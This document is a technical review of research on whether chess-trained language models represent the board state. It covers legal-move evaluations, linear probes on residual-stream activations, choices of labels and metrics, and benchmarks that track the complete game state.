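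Another suggestion is that the model may partly be imitating moves from its training games, because checking that paths are clear and kings are safe may be hard to learn as a general procedure. An imitator would do worst on moves that people don't make, which fits the results. But a model that computed the rules imperfectly might also do worst in unfamiliar cases, so the counts can't show whether the model has learned the rules.

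### Why a low R-precision need not mean ignorance of the rules

The plain UCI model trained on 200,000 games rarely ranked an illegal move first, but its R-precision was 85.6%, meaning that roughly one in seven of its top-ranked squares was illegal. One possible interpretation is that the model has learned the common moves well and the rest only vaguely.

The explanation from the training games is less damning. Players ignore many legal moves, so the loss hardly depends on how the model ranks those moves. In the opening, the bishop can legally go to a6, but Black's pawn on b7 would take it. If the model gives 0.1% to a6 and 0.2% to the illegal square g2, its R-precision for the prompt drops to 80%. The model's average loss per move is about 2.0 (the natural logarithm of its perplexity, 7.7). The 0.2% on g2 adds only about a thousandth of that, 0.002, so training puts almost no pressure on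 the model to correct the error.

A perfect predictor would still score 100%, because it would assign zero probability to illegal moves and some probability to every legal move. An R-precision below 100% therefore reflects a real defect in how the model ranks very unlikely moves. But a model could represent the board accurately and the rules adequately and still rank those moves badly.

The results with RAP partly support this interpretation. The RAP model trained on 200,000 games could almost always locate its movable pieces, yet its R-precision was 86.1%, hardly better than without RAP. Failure to track the moving piece therefore doesn't explain the low score. The model may still fail to track the pieces that block the move, which the starting-square tasks test only indirectly.

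A similar argument applies to the prompts about other pieces, even though those errors are in the model's first choice. The probability of a whole move is the probability of its starting square multiplied by the probability of its ending square given that start. Training adjusts the second factor only for starting squares that players chose. Toshniwal shows a position in which Black is in check and the queen on c8 has a single legal move, to c7, where White can take it. The model predicted c6, which is illegal. Hardly any player would move the queen there, so the training games contain almost no examples of what comes after c8 in such a position.

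### How much of the game the model has to see

Models with restricted access to earlier moves, such as the LSTM and the model with the 50-token limit, did worse than the full transformer. The table gives a fuller comparison, using legal-move accuracy for the ending square of the piece that the player moved.

| Network | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
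| Transformer, last 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |
| LSTM with RAP | 59.5% | 77.5% | 92.8% |

Performer is a transformer that approximates full attention with less computation. Its published scores for 200,000 training games are identical to those of the 50-token transformer on all five measures, including legal-move accuracy, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Performer's error counts, which are reported separately, add up to 42 in 1,000, matching its listed legal-move accuracy of 95.8%. The row for the 50-token transformer is therefore probably a copying mistake, and its true score at 200,000 games is uncertain. The results for the two smaller training sets don't have this problem and show losses of 4.5 and 6.9 points.

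Fifty tokens cover between a quarter and a half of a test prefix, but the model may still have some access to older moves. If the limit applies separately in each layer, as is usual for this kind of attention, a vector can collect information from 50 tokens back, and a later vector can collect it from that one in the next layer. Over twelve layers, information could travel the length of a whole game this way. A rook that hasn't moved for 60 moves would still be traceable, but only if the vectors in between carried its position forward. A network with full attention can look up the old moves directly. The lower scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of passing the board along as much as a lack of information.

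The LSTM has to carry all its information about earlier moves forward in a fixed-size memory. It did worst on the two smaller training sets, 14 and 19 points below the full transformer, but closed most of the gap when trained on 200,000 games. It also had only 24 to 32 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 85 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory versus attention. RAP helped the transformer most on the smallest set, where it didn't help the LSTM, but it improved the LSTM's result on the middle set by nearly four points.

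The newer fixed-size-memory networks in *Chess-World-Model* don't share the LSTM's disadvantage. With about 8 million parameters, the three designs recovered the complete game state in 96.6% to 99.1% of positions from human games, compared with 74.4% for a transformer of similar size. Even the largest networks were less accurate on very long games. The biggest version of one memory-based design, Gated DeltaNet, was right in 98.7% of positions from random games cut to the length of human ones, but in only 61.2% when the games ran to their natural end, after 328 single moves on average.

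### The same questions for general language models

The ending-square prompt is ordinary text, so researchers can give it to any language model without access to its activations. Toshniwal added the task to BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. *ChessGPT* then used it to test models trained on chess writing as well as game records. One of its prompts is f2f4 d7d5 g1, and the right answers are h3 and f3, since White's own pawn still keeps the g1 knight from moving to e2.

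General language models can also be asked to write out the whole board, which a network with a vocabulary of 77 tokens cannot do. *ChessGPT* prompted models for the position in FEN, and the boards from its two baseline models scored below 10% for similarity to the true one.

Similarity can be a misleading score for a board. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that a board with one king missing is over 98% correct square by square, although no game can continue from it. They scored a predicted board $\tilde{S}$ by the moves that it allows. A program plays $m$ random legal moves from the predicted board and checks whether the same sequence is legal on the true board $S$:

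$$p_m = P(\text{the sequence is legal on } S \mid \text{it was drawn at random from } \tilde{S}).$$

The test gets harder as the move sequences get longer. If each move has a 90% chance of being legal on the true board, a sequence of four has only a 66% chance. Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves and asked for the board in FEN. With four-move sequences, the average score was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves, so GPT-4o did far better than chance early in the game, but its boards soon became almost useless for predicting legal play. A low score is weak evidence about what the model tracks internally because, as Harang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may follow the game but fail at writing FEN, and the result depends heavily on the wording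 of the request.

The idea behind RAP also works outside chess. Toshniwal applied it to BART, a language model already trained on ordinary text, using short texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Some training examples included a description of each beaker's contents before the next sentence. After this training, a special marker was enough to make the model write out the contents. The added descriptions made the model better at both describing the beakers' contents and predicting the next sentence.

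Earlier researchers had trained probes on a version of BART that had not seen these descriptions, and recovered the state of the beakers with fair accuracy. But when Toshniwal tested the predictions of a model like this, they were close to chance, which suggests that the model either had not captured the state of the beakers or did not use it to choose the next sentence.

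## Training a probe for the 64 squares

Unlike a prompt, a linear probe covers all 64 squares, including empty ones and those with the opponent's pieces, and takes the network's intermediate activations as input.

### The recipe

Training a probe takes six steps:

1. Freeze the trained chess model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose the tokens at which to read it.
3. Run the model on new games and store the residual-stream vector at each chosen token, for every layer of interest.
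4. Replay the same games with a chess library and record what stands on each square at each chosen token.
5. Train a linear classifier for each square and layer to predict those labels.
6. Test the classifiers on games that appear in neither the model's training data nor the probe's.

If the model isn't frozen, training the probe can also train the model to encode the board in its activations. A high probe score would then be weak evidence of what the model learns from next-move prediction alone. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trains some probes jointly with the model and the others only after freezing it.

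The classifier is the one introduced earlier, now with an index for the layer:

$$P_{i,l} = \text{softmax}(A_l\,W_{i,l}),$$

where $A_l$ is the vector of 512 numbers after layer $l$, and $W_{i,l}$ is the table of 512 by 13 weights for square $i$ at that layer. Take the opening from before, with White about to play its fourth move, and let the square be f1. Suppose the probe's score is 6 for "my bishop", 2 for "empty" and 0 for each of the other eleven labels. The softmax then gives "my bishop" a probability of 96%. The loss for the square is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, here about 0.04. If f1 had really been empty, the loss would have been about 4.

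The classifier for one square has 512 × 13 = 6,656 weights, so the classifiers for the whole board have 64 × 6,656 = 425,984 per layer and side to move. Karvonen trained separate sets for White's turns and Black's turns at every layer. For the 8-layer model, this comes to about 6.8 million weights, more than a quarter as many as the model itself has. This total overstates the classifiers' capacity, because each one computes only thirteen weighted sums and their results are never combined.

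Karvonen trained the probes for five passes through the data with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls unneeded weights towards zero. Training probes on the 8-layer model with Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, takes about ten minutes on a small consumer graphics card.

Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The split has to keep whole games together because consecutive positions differ by a single move, so randomly splitting positions would put near-copies of the training boards into the test set.

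The code packs these games into one rectangular array, so they must all be the same length. It drops games shorter than 365 characters (about half of them), cuts the rest off at that point, and then drops roughly the quarter with the fewest moves. In PGN, 365 characters hold about 33 turns. The data therefore includes many openings and middlegames but few endgames, and the scores don't measure the probes' accuracy on move 60. Each game must also begin with a semicolon, a start marker, because the model works less well without it.

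Each game has about 33 positions for each side, so 10,000 games provide some 300,000 training examples for each square's 6,656 weights. With that many examples per weight, overfitting is not much of a risk.

### Which token to read

Karvonen's probes read the model's activations at the full stop before White's move and at the space before Black's. The model has to predict the first character of a new move at these points, so a representation of the board should be most useful there.

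The labels for each token must describe the board at that point in the game. At the end of "3.d4 h6 4.", Black's pawn is on h6, but White's bishop is still on f1. If White's next move is Bb5, a label taken one move too late would put the bishop on b5, even though that move is not yet in the model's input. This error is easy to miss because most moves change only two of the 64 squares, so a probe with labels one move off could still score close to 97%.

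For games in UCI notation, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* applies its probe at the token that completes each move. This is usually the destination square, but in e7e8q it is the promotion letter. A separate chess program must identify these tokens, because e8 can either complete a king's move or come before a promotion letter.

The two notations also differ in how much computation the model can do between a move and the point where the probe reads the board. When the probe reads the board at b5 in the UCI move f1b5, the model has only that token's layers to update the board. In PGN, the probe reads the board for Black's turn just one space after White's move, but a space, a move number and a full stop come between Black's move and the reading for White's turn. The model runs all its layers on each of these tokens, and its attention heads can copy results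 from one to the next. The board may therefore be easier to read in PGN for reasons that have little to do with how well the model tracks the pieces.

### Which labels to use

Under mine/yours labels, the black knight on c6 is "yours" before White plays Bb5 and "mine" afterwards, while its absolute label stays the same.

If a probe is used only on White's turns, "mine" always means white and "yours" always means black. The two labelling schemes then give the same thirteen classes under different names, and training produces the same weights and accuracy with either. The choice matters only when one probe is used on both sides' turns. If the activations encode "mine" and "yours", a probe with absolute labels then has the same problem as in the Othello work, because no weighted sum of the activations can recover black and white.

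Karvonen adopted mine/yours labels from Nanda and colleagues but trained a separate set of 64 probes for each side, so accuracy would have been the same with absolute (white/black) labels. It therefore isn't evidence of which scheme the model uses. One test would be to train a single set of probes on all turns, once with each kind of label, and compare the scores. Another would be to check whether the "my bishop on f1" weights from White's turns point in the same direction as those from Black's.

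In Othello, a single probe for both sides works well as long as the labels switch with the turn. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained such probes on Othello-GPT, and they classified about 99.4% of squares correctly in 1,000 unseen games. The two sides are less symmetrical in chess. A white pawn on e4 has advanced two squares and attacks d5 and f5, while a black pawn on e4 has advanced three and attacks d3 and f3. A model could well represent "my pawn on e4" differently for White and Black, which separate probes allow for.

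*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses absolute labels, as Li and colleagues did for Othello, and probes the final layer. A low score would be hard to interpret, because the model might not represent the board, might represent pieces as mine and yours rather than white and black, or might have lost some of the board information by the last layer, where the vector is used to predict the next token.

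### What Karvonen's probes recover

The best probe on the 16-layer model labelled 99.6% of squares correctly, and the best on the 8-layer model 99.1%. Probes on randomly initialized copies of the same networks got 74.7% and 75.0%. Probes on the untrained networks therefore mislabel about 16 squares per board, while the best probe on the trained 16-layer network mislabels about one square in every four boards.

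Probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer model. The 16-layer model doesn't reach a comparable level until layer 12, though its peak is slightly higher. Karvonen found this surprising, since one might expect the deeper network to compute the board state as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. But the training loss depends only on the final output, so it doesn't favor computing the board state before later layers need it.

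The code numbers layers from zero, so the saved files for layers 5 and 11 contain the probes that the paper places at layers 6 and 12. *From States to Dynamics* also numbers layers from zero. Its Othello probes scored 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% on the last three of eight layers, so the choice among these layers hardly matters in that model.

Square accuracy counts empty squares, which make up half the board at the start of a game and more after every capture. Karvonen therefore also gives an F1 score for each label. F1 combines precision $p$ (of the squares that the probe labels "my rook", the share that hold one) with recall $r$ (of the squares that hold my rook, the share that the probe finds):

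$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

A probe can't get a high F1 for rooks by labelling nearly every square empty. The scores below come from layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model.

| Label | 8 layers, mine | 8 layers, yours | 16 layers, mine | 16 layers, yours | 16 layers untrained, mine | 16 layers untrained, yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
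| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

Empty squares scored 0.993 with 8 layers, 0.997 with 16 and 0.818 with 16 untrained layers.

No kind of piece accounts for most of the errors. The probes classify the mover's own pieces better than the opponent's, for every type in the 8-layer model and for every type except pawns in the 16-layer model. One possible reason is that the opponent moved last, so the latest change to the board always involves an opponent's piece. Another is that the model has to predict a move by one of the mover's own pieces, which makes an exact record of them more useful. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

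The opponent's king has the lowest score in the 16-layer model, which is odd because kings rarely move and are never captured. Castling might contribute, since its PGN notation doesn't name any square.

Karvonen also plotted the probe's scores as heat maps, one label at a time. The map for the black king shows extremely low scores across White's side of the board. The probe's confidence that the king is not there could come partly from where black kings usually stand, since a probe also learns such regularities.

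### Probes on a UCI model

Davis and colleagues probed their 12-layer UCI model at tokens in the middle of a move as well as at its end. They sorted these tokens into five phases: White's starting square, White's ending square, Black's starting square, Black's ending square, and promotion letters for either side. Each phase has its own probe for every square and layer. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the probes for one phase at one layer have 64 × 13 × 768 = 638,976 weights. Training the probes for all 60 combinations of layer and phase took about eight hours on a laptop graphics card.

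The labels mark pieces as white or black, rather than as the current player's or the opponent's, on the grounds that the two sides' strategies differ far more in chess than in Othello. The choice hardly matters in practice, because each starting-square or ending-square phase belongs to one player, which makes the two kinds of label equivalent. Only the promotion probe covers both sides. It probably has very little data, because the training set contains just the last five tokens of each of 120,000 games, and only about one token in a thousand is a promotion letter.

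The scores rise through the first half of the network and fall slightly after layer 8. The layer 0 score comes from a probe on the token and position embeddings, before any layer has run.

| Layer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
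| 9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

*Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, an earlier two-page summary by Davis and Sukthankar (2025), reports accuracy, F1, precision and recall that each average above 0.90 and exceed 0.94 at layers 7 and 8. These four metrics are not independent, since recall equals accuracy at every layer in the full results, as it must when recall is averaged over labels weighted by how common each label is. The F1 is probably weighted in the same way, so empty squares dominate it and it isn't comparable with Karvonen's F1 for a single kind of piece.

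At 95%, the probe gets about three squares wrong on each board, roughly twelve times as many as Karvonen's best. It would be a mistake to conclude that the UCI model tracks the board less well, since it makes legal moves at least as often as Karvonen's models do. The two sets of probes differ in almost everything else:

| | PGN probes (Karvonen) | UCI probes (Davis) |
|---|---|---|
| Best square accuracy | 99.6% and 99.1% | about 95% |
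| Part of the game | about the first 33 turns | the last five tokens |
| Tokens | between moves | within and between moves |
| Training games | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Positions per game, for each probe | about 33 | at most 1 |
| Numbers in each vector | 512 | 768 |

The gap seems most likely to come from the part of the game the positions are taken from. Karvonen's positions include the opening of every game, when most pieces are still on their starting squares. By the end of a game, most of the surviving pieces have moved, often several times, so the probe has to locate them on other squares. Final positions have more empty squares, which should make the task easier, but probably not by enough to offset this.

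Davis and colleagues trained the probes on the 120,000 Lichess games from January 2013 and don't describe a separate test set, so the UCI scores may come from the training games. If they do, they are too high, but the effect should be small with 120,000 examples for 9,984 weights per square. Using the same procedure on both models would give the cleanest comparison.

### Piece type plus colour

Training does not require the thirteen columns of a probe's weight table to be related, so the weights for a white bishop on f1 need not resemble those for a black bishop or a white knight on f1. In a January 2026 preprint of the same study, Davis and colleagues tested whether the columns are related. They trained two more probes, one to predict only the type of piece on each square and one to predict only its colour. They then compared every sum of one colour column and one type column with each column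 of the original probe.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each piece, the most similar sum was the one with the right colour and the right type. Davis and colleagues concluded that the weights of the joint probe are approximately

$$W_{\text{type and colour}} \approx W_{\text{type}} + W_{\text{colour}}.$$

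On this reading, the activations for a white bishop on f1 contain one part for "white on f1" and another for "bishop on f1". Eight directions per square, six for piece types and two for colours, would capture most of the information captured by twelve directions, one for each combination of type and colour.

The position of the best match is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Imagine a model with no such structure, in which each of the twelve kinds of piece has its own direction, all of equal length and perpendicular to one another. A type probe would then tend to learn the sum of the white-bishop and black-bishop directions, and a colour probe the sum of the six white ones. Adding the two gives the white-bishop direction twice and six other directions once each. The similarity of this sum to the white-bishop direction is

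$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 6 \times 1^2}} \approx 0.63.$$

Sums with the wrong type or colour reach at most 0.32, so the right sum would win even in this model.

The size of the best similarity therefore distinguishes a real sum, where it is near 1, from the unstructured case, where it is nearer 0.63. The preprint describes the approximation as good and shows the similarities as heat maps, but it bases its argument on where the highest values fall. The journal version repeats the conclusion in its introduction but omits the analysis. The finding is plausible and could be checked with just the actual similarity values.

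### Structure shared across squares

Even if type and colour add up on each square, an ordinary linear probe learns f1 and g1 separately, as though the two squares had nothing in common. Lee and colleagues looked for structure shared across squares, using Othello-GPT and no chess model. Their tensor product probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each label (mine, yours or empty), and a linear map $M$ that turns the model's activations $h$ into a small matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

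$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c, \qquad B = M(h).$$

The square and label vectors are the same for every position, and only $B$ changes. In the version that Lee and colleagues analysed most closely, each square vector has 52 numbers and each label vector has two. One of the two main directions among the label vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours".

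The tensor product probe matches the linear probes' 99% accuracy with fewer weights. To test whether this was simply because the linear probes' weights were redundant, Lee and colleagues compressed those weights directly using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table of numbers with fewer numbers. With the same number of weights as the tensor product probe, the compressed version reached only 85% accuracy. It needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%.

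The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the labels don't indicate which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to adjacent squares, and most of the rest belong to squares in the same row, column or diagonal.

Part of this pattern could come from the game rather than the model, because neighbouring squares in Othello tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up random vectors for the contents of real Othello boards. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for the real model, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen contents. The game's statistics thus account for some of the geometry, but much of it seems to come from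 Othello-GPT.

Lee and colleagues note that with 64 numbers per square, their probe is the linear probe written in another form, so the interesting results depend on the compressed version. They don't claim that the network stores the board as a tensor product. A researcher also has to choose the structure in advance, and other structures work too, since a variant that replaces each square's vector with one for its row and one for its column was almost perfectly accurate.

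Chess would be a harder test than Othello. A linear probe for chess has 832 directions per layer instead of 192, and the squares differ more from one another because pawns never stand on the first or last row and each bishop stays on squares of one colour.

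## Judging whether the probe's score is good

Karvonen's best probe labels 99.6% of squares correctly, which leaves on average about one wrong square in every four boards. How good that score is depends on how the errors are spread across boards and how many squares are easy to guess.

### From squares to boards

If a probe's square accuracy is $a$, it gets an average of $64(1-a)$ squares wrong per board. If errors on different squares were independent, it would get the whole board right with probability $a^{64}$. The lowest possible whole-board accuracy is $1-64(1-a)$, which happens when no board has more than one error.

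| Probe | Square accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Whole-board accuracy if errors are independent | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 16 layers | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% |
| Karvonen, blog post | 99.2% | 0.51 | 60% | 49% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | 99.1% | 0.58 | 56% | 42% |
| Davis and colleagues | 95% | 3.2 | 4% | 0% |

In the LessWrong comments on Karvonen's blog post, a reader noted that a probe could classify 99.2% of squares correctly and still get the whole board right in only 50% of positions, and asked whether Karvonen had checked. Karvonen answered other comments but not this one, and the later paper doesn't give whole-board accuracy either.

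The reader's estimate of 50% is close to the worst case. Probe errors tend to come in pairs, because a probe that misses a bishop's move from f1 to b5 gets both squares wrong. If every error were paired this way, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that about 88% of boards were fully right.

Programs that read chess positions from images face the same problem, and their developers do report both the average number of wrong squares per board and the share of boards with no errors. The system in *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) averages 0.28 wrong squares per board, about as many as Karvonen's best probe, and gets 76.6% of boards perfect, close to the 76% expected if errors were independent. An older system, Chesscog, averages 0.15 wrong squares and gets 93.9% of boards perfect, compared with an expected 86%, because its errors are concentrated on a few boards. The formula is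 therefore only a rough guide, and there is little reason to rely on it, since anyone who has run a probe on all 64 squares can count the perfect boards.

### Squares that are easy to guess

After White's 4.Bb5 in the opening used throughout this report, seven pieces have moved and none has been captured. A "probe" that always outputs the starting position, regardless of the moves, would therefore be wrong on 14 squares and right on 50, for a square accuracy of 78%. This is slightly higher than the accuracy of Karvonen's probes on untrained networks.

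Piece accuracy removes part of this advantage by leaving out every square that is empty and that the probe also labels empty:

$$\text{piece accuracy} = \frac{\text{occupied squares labelled correctly}}{\text{squares that hold a piece or are predicted to hold one}}.$$

In the example, 32 squares hold a piece and the probe wrongly predicts a piece on seven empty squares, so piece accuracy is calculated over 39 squares. The probe is right on the 25 pieces that haven't moved, which gives a piece accuracy of 64%. But it locates none of the seven pieces that moved, and its whole-board accuracy is zero.

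Later in the game, the pieces have left their starting squares, but more squares are empty. Suppose six pieces remain and the probe labels two of their squares empty. Its square accuracy is 62 out of 64, or 97%, while its piece accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Labelling the entire board empty would give a square accuracy of 91%.

Early positions also raise the score because many games share the same opening moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, 17% of the move sequences scored in the human test games also occur in the training games, counting every position from the start of each game. A network could have memorized those boards. Memorization didn't explain the high scores in that paper, since the largest networks still recovered the complete state in 99.93% to 99.98% of positions after the repeated sequences were excluded. A smaller network or a weaker probe might depend more on the repeated sequences.

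Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general correction for easy guesses. The researcher estimates a floor, which is the score that some simple part of the input already allows, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then its share of the distance between them:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

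Garg defines this measure for $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction explains, but the same calculation works for accuracy. In chess the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. With the untrained network's 74.7% as the floor, Karvonen's 99.6% covers 24.9 of the 25.3 percentage points between floor and ceiling, or 98%. Garg's definition bases the floor on a simple part of the input, so the move number alone would fit it better than an untrained network.

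The floor and ceiling both depend on the data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then tested them on data with a different balance of noise. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 78% to 82%. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the network's representation had got worse. For a chess probe, scores from openings and endgames need separate floors, because a square accuracy of 97% is good if guessing gets 75% but poor if guessing gets 91%.

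### Hiding the easy squares

The most direct check is to leave out the easy squares and score the probe again. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) did this for an 8-layer chess model by ignoring empty squares and any piece on its starting square. The linear probe read the activations after layer 6 at the full stop before each of White's moves. Its F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

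The probe therefore locates pieces that have moved almost as well as those that haven't, so easy squares account for only part of its score. F1 also distinguishes the trained network from an untrained one much more clearly than square accuracy does. A linear probe on a randomly initialized network has an F1 of only 0.26 for piece positions. In Karvonen's earlier comparison by square accuracy, a probe on the untrained network scored 75%, which left little room to distinguish a good probe from a mediocre one.

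The same check had a much larger effect on a different way of reading the board. Karvonen and colleagues mainly studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. They looked for SAE features that were at least 95% precise for some piece on some square, such as a knight on f3, and predicted that piece on that square whenever one of those features was active. An SAE trained on the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, had an F1 of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when those pieces were hidden. Nearly all of the higher score came from how far into the game text the SAE was applied, which indicates roughly which pieces are still on their starting squares.

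At layer 6, the best SAE reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.85, well below the linear probe's 0.98. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't capture all the information in the activations. So a method can score low even when the activations contain the information it is meant to extract.

### Probes on the final layer

András Balogh and Márk Jelasity report square accuracy and piece accuracy in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Their probes read the last layer of 12-layer UCI models. For half of the 24 models, they froze the model and then trained the probe on 50,000 of the model's training games. For the other half, they trained the model and the probe together. They tested all the probes on 15,000 games that neither the model nor the probe had seen.

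The table covers the 12 models trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

| Training games | Square accuracy, frozen model | Piece accuracy, frozen model | Square accuracy, trained jointly | Piece accuracy, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 78.6% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
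| 500,000 Millionbase | 90.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96.4% | 88.6% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 16 million Lichess | 97.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

For the frozen Lichess model, the probe gets 97.0% of all squares right. Its piece accuracy, which counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one, is 91.8%. Both figures come from the same errors, about 1.9 wrong squares per board, because a square that is empty and predicted to be empty can't be an error. Piece accuracy divides those errors by roughly 24 squares instead of 64, so its error rate is more than twice as high. (The published tables label this model's column "LC8M", although the dataset has 16 million games.)

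Piece accuracy also falls as the game goes on, while square accuracy stays high because the probe correctly labels the growing number of empty squares. Balogh and Jelasity tried to correct this bias by giving squares with an actual or predicted piece 2 to 20 times as much weight in the probe's training. Piece accuracy improved only slightly, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A training loss that favors "empty" therefore can't be the only cause of the weak late-game results. A linear probe on the last layer may be unable to find some pieces.

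Balogh and Jelasity's results don't support their claim that most of their probes are on par with Karvonen's or better. Eight of the 24 probes exceed Karvonen's best score of 99.6%, and all eight were trained jointly with the model. Joint training also teaches the model to encode the board, so only the probes on frozen models are comparable with Karvonen's. The best of these reaches 97.3%, which means about 1.7 wrong squares per board, between six and seven times as many as Karvonen's best. The perfect scores from joint training show that a 12-layer transformer can compute the board and keep it in its last layer, but a model trained only to predict moves may not do so.

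Balogh and Jelasity's lower probe scores don't establish that their models track the board less well than Karvonen's. Karvonen chose the best layer, while Balogh and Jelasity always used the last, and their test games run to as many as 75 turns instead of about 33. A final-layer probe may reveal little of what a model tracks. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe gets about ten squares wrong per board, yet the model plays legal moves 96% of the time.

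The result for the Lichess model also bears on the choice of labels. Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes on the chess model worked with mine/yours labels and failed with white/black ones. Balogh and Jelasity used white/black labels, with a single probe for both players' moves, and still got 97.0%. That score should be impossible if the model encodes pieces only as "mine" and "yours". Their UCI model may encode absolute colour, perhaps alongside relative colour, or the two notations may lead to different representations.

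### What the 64 squares leave out

Even a perfect reading of all 64 squares doesn't determine which moves are legal. After 4.Bb5 in the opening, the squares between White's king and the rook on h1 are empty, so White can usually castle on the next turn. But if a longer game reaches the same arrangement of pieces after White's king has moved to e2 and back, White can no longer castle.

En passant, a special pawn capture, depends on the last move. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black plays d7d5. On the next turn only, White may capture the black pawn by playing e5d6, as if it had moved only one square. If the black pawn had come from d6 instead, the board would look identical but the capture would be illegal.

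The side to move matters too, but Karvonen's probes didn't have to find it, because each set covers only one player's turns.

Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for several of these facts and for others that follow from the position. All F1 scores below are for White's turns, after layer 6.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| White still has the right to castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
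| White has a legal en passant capture | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| White is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Which squares White can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The probe reaches 0.89 for castling even on the untrained network, because players usually lose the right to castle as the game goes on and PGN has a special symbol for it. This makes the perfect castling score less impressive. The en passant result is stronger evidence, since predicting en passant requires recent information that the probe doesn't get from the untrained network.

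Check is easy for a different reason. PGN marks it with a plus sign a few characters before the point where the probe reads, so the trained model could get a perfect score by copying the sign forward. The untrained model's score of zero doesn't rule this out, because random attention heads have not learned to copy. A floor in Garg's sense, based on the last few characters of text, would be close to 1.00 here.

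A pinned piece can't move without exposing its king, so recognizing pins is necessary for legal play. The probe's 0.67 suggests that the model doesn't represent pins in a simple linear form at this layer. Karvonen and colleagues note that further experiments would be needed to find out whether it represents them at all. The model may work out pins only in later layers, or only for the piece it is about to move.

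### Tracking the complete state

The *Chess-World-Model* benchmark, built by Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons, requires all these facts at once. After every move, a network must predict 75 labels from the moves so far. There are 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, four for castling rights, two for the file and rank of a possible en passant capture, and four for two counters. One counter gives the move number, and the other counts single moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for draws. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right. The labels leave out earlier positions, which a player needs to claim a draw by repetition.

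These networks learn from the correct labels, so their scores indicate how well a network can track the game when that is its only task. Walker and Lyons trained them on about ten million Lichess games from March 2025 and tested them on three sets of 10,000 games: human games from April 2025, games of random legal moves, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human games.

The comparison is between a transformer and three recurrent designs, which keep a fixed-size memory. The table gives the share of positions in which all 75 labels were right. The smallest networks have about 3 million parameters and the largest 35 to 43 million.

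| Design | Human games, smallest network | Human games, largest | Random games at human length, largest | Full random games, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7% | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
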